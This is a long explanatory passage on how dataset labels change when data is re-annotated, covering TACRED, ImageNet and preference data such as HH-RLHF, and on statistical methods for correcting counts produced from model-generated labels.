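On the revised test set, the models' average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1. Part of that rise comes from the review's focus on labels that most models had failed to match, because changing those labels could raise the average much more than lower it.

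### How much of the 23.9% could be redefinition

*Re-TACRED* (Stoica, Platanios and Poczos, 2021) then relabelled the whole dataset. Its 243 crowdworkers had to score perfectly on a test before starting, and one in five sentences had a known answer, to catch guessing. The new labels differed from the old ones for 23.9% of sentences, and the paper's summary calls all those old labels "incorrect".

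But the researchers had also rewritten parts of the schema.

| Case | Under the old schema | Under the new schema |
|---|---|---|
| A person and their own pronoun ("Holly shows off her jewelry") | No label clearly covered it; workers often chose "no relation" or "other family" | "Identity" |
| One organisation inside another (LinkedIn and Microsoft) | "Parents" if owned, "member of" if there by choice | "Member of" in both cases |
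| An organisation and a place | "Headquarters" | "Branch", which covers any office |
| "He is a native of Potomac" | City of birth and city of residence both fit | City of birth only |

The identity relation alone accounts for a large part of the difference. Sentences about a person and their own pronoun make up nearly 10% of TACRED. The closest old relation, "alternate names", covered only different names for the same person, so almost all of these sentences must have changed label. That is nearly 10 of the 23.9 percentage points, or about two-fifths. (The researchers also removed some sentences, which could move this estimate by a point or two.)

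Most of those old labels were also reasonable. Only 8.6% of all the changes, or about 2 points, were from one relation to another, so at most 2 points' worth of identity sentences can have had the old label "other family". The rest had the label "no relation", which is a fair answer when the schema has no category for the link between a woman and the word "her".

The other redefinitions add to this, but Stoica and colleagues report them as percentages of each relation, not as sentence counts. Labels for an organisation's location became 67.5% more common on average, and nearly all of the added sentences had been labelled "no relation". The researchers attribute this mainly to the wider definitions and better handling of wrong types. Labels for city of birth rose by 41.8%, and more than half of the added sentences had been labelled as city of residence.

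Changed answer options explain some of the remaining differences between old and new labels. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, about 5% had the wrong type recorded for at least one phrase. The Thomas More Law Center, for example, was recorded as a person. The original workers saw only relations that fitted the recorded types, so the right answer was not among their options. The new workers could report a wrong type and choose from a broader list. The old labels on such sentences may well be wrong, but workers who chose "no relation" made no mistake given the options they had.

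| Possible cause | Share of the 23.9 points |
|---|---|
| New "identity" relation | Nearly 10 |
| Options that left out the right answer | Somewhere from 0 to 5 |
| Other redefinitions, mistakes in either round, and different people | The remaining 9 to 14 |

So at most about 14% of the old labels can be wrong under the old definitions. That would still be twice the error rate in the first check, and some of the labels are clearly mistakes. For example, Alt and colleagues mention a sentence that calls Benjamin Chertoff the cousin of Michael Chertoff. The crowdworkers labelled it "no relation", although the old schema had "other family" for such cases.

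The example of the native of Potomac shows that a label's correctness can depend on who checks it. Alt and colleagues labeled a similar sentence with both birth and residence because they thought the word "native" justified both. Stoica and colleagues ruled out residence for any sentence containing "native". A crowdworker who had chosen "city of residence" would be half right according to Alt and colleagues and wrong according to Stoica and colleagues.

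### What the better scores show

The three models that Stoica and colleagues tested scored an average of 14.3 F1 points higher on the relabelled dataset. Much of this gain comes from the identity relation, which is easy to predict and covers about a quarter of the sentences that now have any relation. Two of the models scored about 88 on it, compared with 0 on the old "alternate names" relation it replaced.

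The researchers also ran a comparison limited to relations whose definitions they had left alone.

| Gain in F1 over old training labels and old test labels | PA-LSTM | C-GCN | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relations, new training and test labels | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Unchanged relations, new training and test labels | 5.3 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Unchanged relations, old training labels, new test labels | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

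Leaving out the redefined relations cuts the average gain by about half, to 7.4 points. In the last row, where only the test set changes, the gain falls to about 3 points. Some of that gain may come from the removal of 13,739 sentences, most of which were removed because the marked phrase was unclear, as when only "Champions" was marked in "Champions League".

The last row is also the best evidence that the original labels contained real mistakes. All three models were trained on the old convention but did better on the new labels, when they should have done worse if only the convention had changed. SpanBERT's precision, the share of its predicted relations that matched the labels, rose from 74.7% to 84.9%. Many of its apparent false alarms were relations that the crowdworkers had missed.

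Redefinition can also change which model looks better. On relations between two people, PA-LSTM beat C-GCN by 10 points under the old labels and lost by 1 point under the new ones. Stoica and colleagues conclude that the old labels had hidden C-GCN's strength. But these relations gained all the pronoun sentences, so the new labels largely tested the models on a different task. Across all relations, C-GCN led by 0.9 points under the new labels.

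### Guidelines that changed during the work

The TACRED team at least fixed its new definitions before most of the labelling, but the researchers who relabelled ImageNet-1k could not. ImageNet-1k is the best-known test of image recognition, and each of its photographs has one of 1,000 labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators went through the 50,000 validation images. The team had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, using earlier studies of the dataset's faults, but questions about new cases kept coming up in the group chat, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

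The team first asked people to label every object they could find. People zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then switched to labelling what stands out at first sight. It also added markers for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that can only be identified by reading text. It is now going back over finished images with the final guidelines. Until it finishes, two images in the new dataset may have different labels only because people labelled them in different months.

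These choices affect the main findings. Volkov and colleagues report that 33.3% of images need more than one label, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier relabelling projects. They attribute the gap to their original rule of labelling everything.

They also report that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. For 4,150 of these images, the annotators found a valid class but not the original one. The other 1,886, nearly a third of the images with incorrect labels, contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes as the team now defines them. The original process had to give those images some label, so any label it chose would count as an error.

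Other mistakes don't depend on the definitions. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

New labels can be wrong too. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), had annotators recheck 2,972 difficult images. They saw four answers for each image, in random order and without sources: the original label, the team's new label and the predictions of two models, one of them GPT-4o. They accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside the team's label, for 52.6% of the images with a single label and 49.5% of those with several. They judged the team's new label completely wrong for half of the single-label images.

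GPT-4o matched Volkov and colleagues' labels on 34% of these images before the second look and 55% after it, a net change of about one image in five. The team describes them as images on which GPT-4o and the annotators had disagreed, which seems to overstate how often people changed their minds. Hiding the source of each answer made people less likely to defer to the model, though the team accepts that the suggestions may still have influenced them.

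The new labels raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, but by no more than 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet-trained models had also learned patterns specific to the old labels, so they had less to gain when those patterns changed. The new scoring is also more lenient, because a model gets credit for naming any of the valid objects in a picture.

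### Adding "both are bad"

It is harder to call an old preference label mistaken than an old label on a photograph of a snake, because the photograph usually offers a fact to check and the preference often doesn't. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three members of the researchers' lab relabelled 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpfulness part and half from the red-team part. They could mark the "chosen" reply as better, the "rejected" reply as better, both as good or both as bad. The majority answer contradicted the stored order for 25% of pairs, and was "both are bad" for another 25%.

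The second group contains no reversals. The original workers had to pick a reply even if both were terrible. In one case, a user asked for advice on robbing a neighbour and both replies helped with the planning. The old label may still accurately record which reply was worse.

The 25% reversal rate is also less surprising when compared with earlier disagreement between annotators. The lab members went against the stored order on at least a third of the pairs where they had a preference. Anthropic's own researchers had disagreed with the workers about 37% of the time, even without any new options. With only 160 pairs, the true reversal rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%.

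The question had also changed. Anthropic's red-team workers picked the more harmful reply, while the lab members decided for themselves what "better" meant, considering both helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers' label could therefore count against a reply that was slightly more harmful but much more useful, even if the lab members judged it better.

Some reversals look like corrections. One user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for others. The "chosen" reply offered to design a custom game, while the "rejected" one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues count the original worker's choice as a clear mistake, though the user might have meant other board games.

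The researchers then looked for the causes of unreliable labels. Of the pairs on which the three lab members disagreed with each other, they attributed only 2% to mislabelling. They attributed 37% to different thresholds, such as how bad a reply has to be before it counts as useless, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective questions. They give no breakdown for the reversed pairs, so the share of actual mistakes among the 25% is unknown.

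### When a reward model overrules the annotators

Relabelling 160 pairs by hand is manageable, but HH-RLHF's training set has about 161,000. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model instead. The researchers trained it on all the original human choices, scored the same pairs with it, and reversed the label wherever the rejected reply scored higher. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They treated the resulting labels as the ground truth for all their experiments.

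To test the reversals, they trained one chatbot on the original labels and another on the changed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each chatbot's replies to about 4,000 prompts per dataset with those of a version that had not been trained on preferences.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| 25% or 20% reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

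The researchers conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. The gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be due to chance, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could easily be.

A reward model can plausibly be right where an individual worker was wrong, because it learns from all the pairs and scattered mistakes tend to cancel out. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of labels at random in four preference datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The models mostly became less confident instead of learning the opposite preference. Confidence fell especially fast on HH-RLHF, which the researchers take as a sign that its labels were already noisier. Keeping 79% of best accuracy can still leave a model barely better than guessing, since a model that peaked at 70% would fall to about 55%.

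A reward model treats a minority opinion the same way as a mistake. Suppose 700 of 1,000 workers prefer the shorter of two equally good replies and 300 prefer the longer one. The model learns that shorter is better and reverses the 300 labels. The dataset now records unanimous support for short replies, although nobody made a mistake. A chatbot trained on it would also do well with a judge that prefers short replies, and Claude's instructions in this test asked for replies "as concise as possible".

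The win rates therefore show that the changed labels are better for producing replies that Claude prefers, but they can't show that the workers meant to choose the other reply. The evidence would be stronger if people had reviewed a random sample of the reversed pairs without knowing which reply the workers had chosen.

The circularity also affects the paper's main result. To reduce human labelling, RLTHF has a language model label everything and people correct the pairs most likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues report that it matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. But the "human" corrections and the labels used to measure success both came from the ground truth that the reward model had altered. Those alterations had already made the labels easy for another reward model to predict.

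The same applies to the "Human" baseline, which the method beats on HH-RLHF by 58.1% to 55.7%. The baseline's scores on both datasets are identical to those of the reversed labels, so it appears to use the reversed labels. If so, a quarter of its HH-RLHF labels are the opposite of what a person chose, and the method isn't being compared with human judgment as recorded. The comparison may still be useful to someone who wants a cheap way to train a chatbot.

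### Disagreement without a mistake

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often competent people disagree about a pair of replies. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different replies, leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

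They then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Often the request had two sensible readings. When asked to pretend to be a database server, for example, one chatbot described itself as a server and the other produced a command prompt. Length was the most common cause, a factor in 38% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the chatbots' replies were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. Annotators noticed or weighed these errors differently, so even here an annotator's vote may not be a mistake. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

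The researchers inferred these causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators, so the exact shares are uncertain. The votes themselves are enough to show what a second round of labelling should expect. Suppose opinion on the divided MultiPref pairs is split three to one in the wider population. Two people picked at random would then choose opposite replies on

0.39 × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 15%

of all pairs. A team that replaced one annotator with another and changed nothing else would find a "label error rate" of 15%.

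Reward models are poor at telling pairs that divide annotators from pairs on which they agree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores rated the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. So when a model strongly contradicts an old label, the label may be a mistake or the choice may be a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues found that training on every individual vote made the models less confident overall, but no better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

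### People who disagree with themselves

Some labels would change even if the same person answered the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate chatbot replies out of 100. One person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

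The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical exchange twice and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference, usually because there was so little to judge. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, with different considerations coming to mind each time. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general.

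Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

If an old label was nearly random, a new label that contradicts it isn't correcting a mistake. But the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues doesn't support discarding all preference data. They accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, on which people probably do have stable preferences. Preferences are least stable for greetings, because there is nothing to judge, and for questions about values, because people have too much to weigh.

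The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but this figure may be too high. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the two counts added together out of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts.

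The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives 10 to a trivial privacy question, 50 to a doubtful one and 90 to a plan for stalking would look inconsistent, although the ratings may be careful and stable. Filtering on this measure could therefore remove some of the people who distinguish most finely between prompts.

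Filtering would also make the labels stricter, because the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The filtered labels are a better record of what people think if that consistency reflects firmer opinions, but if it comes from rating everything within a theme as about equally bad, filtering replaces one standard of harm with a harsher one. The researchers leave open whether reward models trained on filtered labels would be better.

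## Measuring and limiting the distortion

A team that wants to know how many of its 300 old "unsafe" replies were hateful can ask people to read some of them. Suppose annotators label a random 50 under the new schema and find 20 cases of hate. The best estimate is then 40%, or 120 of the 300. The usual formula for a 95% range is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50)

which gives roughly 26% to 54%, or 79 to 161 replies. (The range is really a little narrower, about 28% to 52%, because the 50 replies are a sixth of the whole set.) The old labels alone allowed anything from 0 to 300.

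### Building a bridge sample

The 50 replies are a small bridge sample, since each now has a label under both schemas. All of them were labeled "unsafe" under the old schema. If the two teams used different thresholds, some of the 700 "safe" replies may also contain hate, so the sample needs replies from every old category.

| Old label | Replies | Relabelled | Found hateful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
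| Unsafe | 300 | 50 | 20 | 20 × 6 = 120 |
| Safe | 700 | 50 | 2 | 2 × 14 = 28 |

Each relabelled "safe" reply represents 14 replies, including itself, so a couple of cases change the estimated total a lot. Finding two cases in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, or 3 to 96 replies. A team that cares about the total should spend more of its budget on the "safe" pile than the few cases found there would suggest. It also has to pick those replies at random rather than choosing ones that look doubtful.

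The table measures how many labels change and leaves the cause open. To separate a changed definition from a change of people, the team can cross the two: it recruits some of the original annotators and some new ones, and within each group assigns people at random to the old or the new instructions. Suppose all four groups label the same replies, with these invented results:

| Share marked unsafe | Old instructions | New instructions |
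|---|---|---|
| Original annotators | 60% | 45% |
| New annotators | 50% | 35% |

An ordinary re-annotation compares only the original annotators under the old instructions (top left) with the new annotators under the new instructions (bottom right), and shows a 25-point drop. Here, 15 points come from the change in instructions and 10 from the change in annotators. If the new instructions had lowered the original annotators' share by 15 points and the new annotators' share by only 2, the two groups would be interpreting the same instructions differently, and no single figure would describe the effect of the definition.

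Researchers can also compare the top-left group's answers with the labels in the old files. Any differences come from fatigue, second thoughts, changes in opinion over the years, or labels that someone altered after collection, not from the new schema or the new annotators.

Random assignment to one set of instructions matters because a person who labels a reply under both may remember the first answer. The design also needs a fair number of replies. If each group labelled a different random 200, chance alone could move that 15-point difference by about 10 points either way. Giving every group the same replies removes the part of this error caused by some groups getting worse replies than others.

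### Correcting a model's count

When a model has already sorted all 300 unsafe replies, people's labels can correct its total. The team needs the model's true-positive rate (the share of hateful replies it tags as hate) and its false-positive rate (the share of other replies it wrongly tags). Then

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The model in the earlier example caught 70% of hateful replies and wrongly tagged 10% of the rest. When it tagged 102 replies, or 34%, the corrected share is (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 40%, or 120 replies. When it tagged 48, or 16%, the corrected share is (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 10%, or 30 replies. Both match the true counts, but the correction recovers only the total, so the team still can't tell which 21 of the 48 tags are right.

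Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in a few lines and notes that it fails if the test flags healthy and sick people equally often, because the denominator is then zero. Even when the rates differ, the correction magnifies errors, and it does so more as the rates get closer. If the test flags 70% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, a one-point error in the reported share becomes 1.7 points after correction, compared with 5 points if it flags only 30% of sick people.

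The error rates are also estimates, and mistakes in them distort the counts for rare categories most. Suppose the team uses a false-positive rate of 10% when the real rate is 13%. The team would correct a reported count of 102 to 120 instead of 111, which is a fairly small error, but it would correct a reported 48 to 30 instead of 16, which is nearly double the right number. If the model had reported only 24 cases, the formula with a 10% rate would return minus 10 hateful replies, and the team would at least know that something was wrong.

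Estimating a 10% false-positive rate to within 3 points takes nearly 400 human-labeled non-hateful replies. For a set of 300 replies, people might as well read them all. The correction makes sense for collections of tens of thousands.

Borrowing error rates from another dataset saves money, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it can badly bias a corrected figure when the model is weak, and that comparisons are at risk if the same rates are used for both sides. Suppose 30% of replies are hateful in both a 2022 and a 2025 collection. The model catches 70% of them in each, but wrongly tags 10% of the other replies in 2022 and 20% in 2025. It will therefore tag 28% of all replies as hateful in 2022 and 35% in 2025. Correcting both figures with the 2022 rates produces a false rise of nearly 12 points, compared with a false rise of 7 points in the raw figures.

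The range around a corrected share should include the uncertainty in the error rates, but several common methods treat those rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's method accounts for the uncertainty but performs poorly because it relies on a rough approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a newer method for calculating the range when language models grade answers, and a way of choosing the human-labelled items that makes the range narrower.

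### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Another approach takes the model's overall rate and adds the average gap between people and the model on a random sample, without estimating error rates. Suppose a model tags 3,400 of 10,000 old "unsafe" replies as hate. People check a random 500 of those replies and tag 200 as hate, while the model tagged 170. The gap is 30 in 500, or 6 points, so the estimate is 34% + 6% = 40%.

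Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. It gives every item a corrected value:

value = model's label + (checked / chance of being checked) × (human label − model's label)

"Checked" is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, so an unchecked reply keeps the model's label. In the example, the chance of being checked is 0.05, so if the model answered "hate" (1) and the person answered "not hate" (0), the value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. That value makes no sense as a label for one reply, but it is so large because it also cancels the same mistake in the 19 unchecked replies that each checked one represents, so that the average over all 10,000 is right. Researchers can then use the values in a regression, for example to test whether one chatbot produces more hate than another.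 In the full method, a second model first learns to predict the human labels from the first model's labels and other details of each item, and its predictions replace the first model's labels.

The method works however biased the model is, as long as the team knows each reply's chance of being checked and that chance is never zero. A team that chose which replies to check by intuition can't use it.

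*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a closely related method with a similar guarantee. How much either method narrows the range depends on how accurate the model is. In the example, 500 human labels alone give a 95% range of 4.2 points either way. Adding labels from a model that catches 70% of hate and wrongly tags 10% of the rest narrows this to 3.6 points, about as good as having 670 human labels. A model that caught 95% and wrongly tagged 2% would narrow it to 1.5 points, as good as having about 2,800.

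If a model is bad enough, counting its labels in full would widen the range. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels, starting from zero. For the weaker model here, the best weight is about 0.64, which brings the range down to 3.3 points. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that storing only the model's top answer can change how efficiently human labels correct the results, so a team should also save the model's probabilities, such as "hate 55%, violence 40%" instead of just "hate".

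If the team uses the same 500 checked replies to train the model and to measure its mistakes, the model will look more accurate than it is and the range will be too narrow. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives this warning for trained models, and rewriting a prompt until it fits the checked replies should cause the same problem. Egami and colleagues avoid this by splitting the human labels into five parts and correcting each part with a model trained on the other four.

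They also tested how many human labels are enough to estimate how common each category is. They made these estimates for 17 datasets that a language model had labelled, using 100 expert labels per dataset.

| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Bias, model labels alone | 9.0 points | 34.8 points |
| How often its 95% range held the true share | 0.6% | 0% |
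| Typical error, 100 expert labels alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical error, both combined | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |

Although the model's labels were 78% accurate, the range calculated from them almost never contained the correct value. The combined method's range contained it about 95% of the time on both datasets. Including the poor toxicity labels improved the combined method's results very little, but didn't make them worse.

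For legacy labels, the main limitation of both methods is that they produce totals and comparisons but no trustworthy label for each reply, so they can't clean a training set. They also treat the new human labels as correct. If the new annotators misread "hate", or define it differently from the old ones, the estimate will reflect their interpretation.

### How often uncorrected labels mislead researchers

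Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured what happens when researchers skip the correction. (The title plays on p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.) They had 18 language models redo the labels for 37 social science tasks, then used the new labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each result with the one from human labels.

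GPT-4o's labels, the best of any model's, showed a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The researchers combine these into an overall risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, barely better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

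High accuracy did little to prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to them 16% of the time. Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models did better, so current ones would probably have a lower risk. The researchers also removed items that annotators disagreed on, which may have made the labelling easier than usual. Part of the risk is unrelated to labelling, because a result close to the threshold for significance can change for almost any reason. Conclusions drawn from 1,000 human labels, with no model involved, were still wrong about 20% of the time because the labels covered only part of the data.

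Corrections worked less well than the theory suggests. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false findings, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more real differences than uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone worked better than any correction. Egami and colleagues had found the opposite, that adding model labels improves on human labels alone. One paper measures the size of the error and the other measures whether the conclusion about statistical significance is right. Also, a guarantee that holds for large samples can fail for small ones. A team that has the human labels can easily calculate the answer with and without the model labels, and should be suspicious if the two results differ much.

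Software for these corrections is free. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists packages for Python and R, including one that handles filled labels used as explanatory variables as well as outcomes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, so a team can check beforehand whether it can afford enough of them to get a useful answer.

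### Leaving the answer open

Someone building a training set needs information about individual items, and it is often safest to record less about each one. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* shows how to combine labels from annotators who used different schemas without first converting them to a single schema. It assumes that each annotator privately picks a label from the full list, with their own error rate, and that the schema then determines which label they record. A fixed table of ones and zeros maps each picked label to the recorded one. For example, "hate" and "violence" both become "unsafe" under a safe/unsafe schema.

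Suppose 30% of replies are hate, 20% are violence and 50% are harmless, and every annotator privately picks the right label 90% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. Ann, who could choose only "safe" or "unsafe", marks a reply "unsafe". Ben, who was asked only whether replies were hateful, marks it "not hate".

| | Hate | Violence | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any labels | 30% | 20% | 50% |
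| After Ann's "unsafe" | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| After Ben's "not hate" as well | 11% | 70% | 19% |

Ann's label makes "harmless" unlikely but leaves hate and violence in the same 3:2 ratio. Separating them requires Ben's answer to a different question. In practice nobody knows the starting shares or the error rates, so the method starts with rough estimates of both, uses them to work out the probable label of each item, updates the estimates from those labels, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

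On the recordings of caged mice, the method predicted held-out annotations better than separate models for each schema did. The paper also reports that F1 rose from 0.785 to 0.864, but on simulated data, because the mice's true behaviour is unknown. The simulation followed the method's own assumptions, which favours the method. The baseline in this comparison ignored the differences between schemas. Accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 84.5% when the mix of schemas resembled the real one, but from 36% to 69% when most labels came from the two least informative schemas.

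The method only works if the table of ones and zeros is right, so it can't handle a word like "harmful" whose meaning has drifted. It gives each annotator one set of error rates for all schemas, although a change of layout alone can alter people's answers. It also assumes that every item has one true label. If all the old annotators used the same safe/unsafe schema, there is no annotator like Ben whose labels separate hate from violence.

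Masked training is simpler. A model that predicts several attributes has an error, or loss, for each, and training normally reduces the sum. Masking leaves the blanks out:

loss = m₁ × L₁ + m₂ × L₂ + … + mₖ × Lₖ

Each m is 1 if a person recorded that attribute and 0 if nobody did. The exchange about the barking dog would therefore teach the model about the verdict but not about the user's intent. This matters because software often stores a blank as 0, and if 0 also means "innocent", the model learns from thousands of judgments that nobody made.

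An old label that only narrows a field's possible values can still be used in training. For example, the old label "unsafe" rules out the harm category "none", so the loss for that field can be −log(1 − P(none)), where P(none) is the model's probability for "none". If P(none) is 20%, the loss is 0.22, and training lowers P(none) without favouring any particular harm.

Masking works well if the items with a recorded attribute resemble the ones without it. If the only old dataset with intent labels consists of red-team prompts, the model will learn about intent from people who were trying to cause trouble, and may then misclassify ordinary users' intent as malicious. Masking also can't teach the model an attribute that no dataset labels.

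### Collecting the missing judgment

The direct solution is to ask people the missing question. The HelpSteer2 dataset allows a good comparison because it contains both ratings and preferences for the same replies. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) published the ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) later added the preferences and the annotators' written reasons for them. Annotators had produced both sets in one sitting. They rated each reply from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose between the two replies on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better".

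In HelpSteer2, the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with annotators' preferences. Agreement was much weaker in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, where students' ratings implied the same preference as their direct choices only 60% of the time. But the students rated and chose at different times, while HelpSteer2's annotators chose just after entering their ratings. The 0.90 figure also comes from averages of the three most similar annotators, after the researchers had dropped the pairs with the widest disagreement. A team converting one person's old ratings should expect much weaker agreement.

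When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases. The researchers see this as evidence that comparisons can show finer differences than a five-point scale, which is probably part of the explanation. But annotators had no option for "equally good", and their instructions told them to choose the shorter reply if everything else was tied. Some of those preferences may therefore reflect only the length rule, which readers would not know about if the instructions had not been published.

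Choosing between ratings and preferences made little difference when training reward models. The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0 on a standard test, and the best trained on preferences alone scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and then preferences raised the score slightly, to 93.7. In early experiments, preferences calculated from the ratings worked less well than preferences people gave directly.

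Training on the written reasons did not improve scores. Models that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 at best, while a similar model trained only on the choices scored 90.0. The reasons are still useful for learning why people chose a reply, because they are the annotators' own accounts rather than later guesses.

### What it costs, and when the originals are gone

HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, with an average of 3.41 annotators per reply, and roughly half of all the annotations were left out of the final data. At that rate, a bridge sample of 500 replies with three usable labels each needs about 3,000 judgments. These would cost $3,000 to $30,000 at Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 each, while relabelling 100,000 replies once would cost $100,000 or more. A bridge sample should also keep the kind of disagreements that HelpSteer2 filtered out, because they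 show how much two people differ under the same schema.

The crossed design costs the most, and teams often can't run all of it. If only the original annotators are missing, new people can still label under both sets of instructions, and the bottom row of the table shows how the definition affects their labels. If only the original instructions are missing, the team can compare how old and new annotators label under the new instructions. Geiger and colleagues' audits imply that fewer than half of the papers they examined printed their instructions, so many teams will have neither the original annotators nor the original instructions.

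Such a team can still relabel a random sample and compare it with the stored labels, which shows how often the labels differ but not why. It can also write two plausible versions of the lost instructions, say one that counts swearing as unsafe and one that doesn't, and have new annotators work under each. If the first version reproduces 85% of the stored labels and the second 70%, the first is the better guess, though some third version might do as well. If both match the stored labels equally well, the team can run its analysis under each to find which conclusions hold either way and so don't depend on the lost instructions.

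Sometimes none of this is worth the money. A team that only wants to train a rough filter can test it on a few hundred new human labels, and if the filter works, the exact meaning of the old labels hardly matters. But readers should expect at least a bridge sample to support a published claim about how common hate is or what annotators valued.

### Keeping the record straight

Whatever the team does, it should keep the old label next to the new one and mark where each value came from. The dog reply might then look like this:

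| Field | Value | Status | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | Unsafe | Explicit | Moderator, choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" |
| New verdict | Unsafe | Inferred | Conversion rule, version 1.2 |
| Harm category | Animal cruelty | Filled | Named model and prompt, probability 81% |
| Severity | 1 to 4 | Inferred | Conversion rule, version 1.2 |
| User intent | Blank | Not asked | |

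Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language* by mapping 119 labels from 18 datasets onto one scheme. Their chart uses dark cells for labels stated in a dataset and light cells for those they inferred. For instance, one dataset has no "abusive" label because everything in it is abusive, so they inferred the label. The scheme also has separate values for "unspecified" and "irrelevant", so a blank doesn't have to stand for both. They left two labels unmapped because replies that push back against hate are sometimes abusive themselves, so either "abusive" or "non-abusive" could have been wrong.

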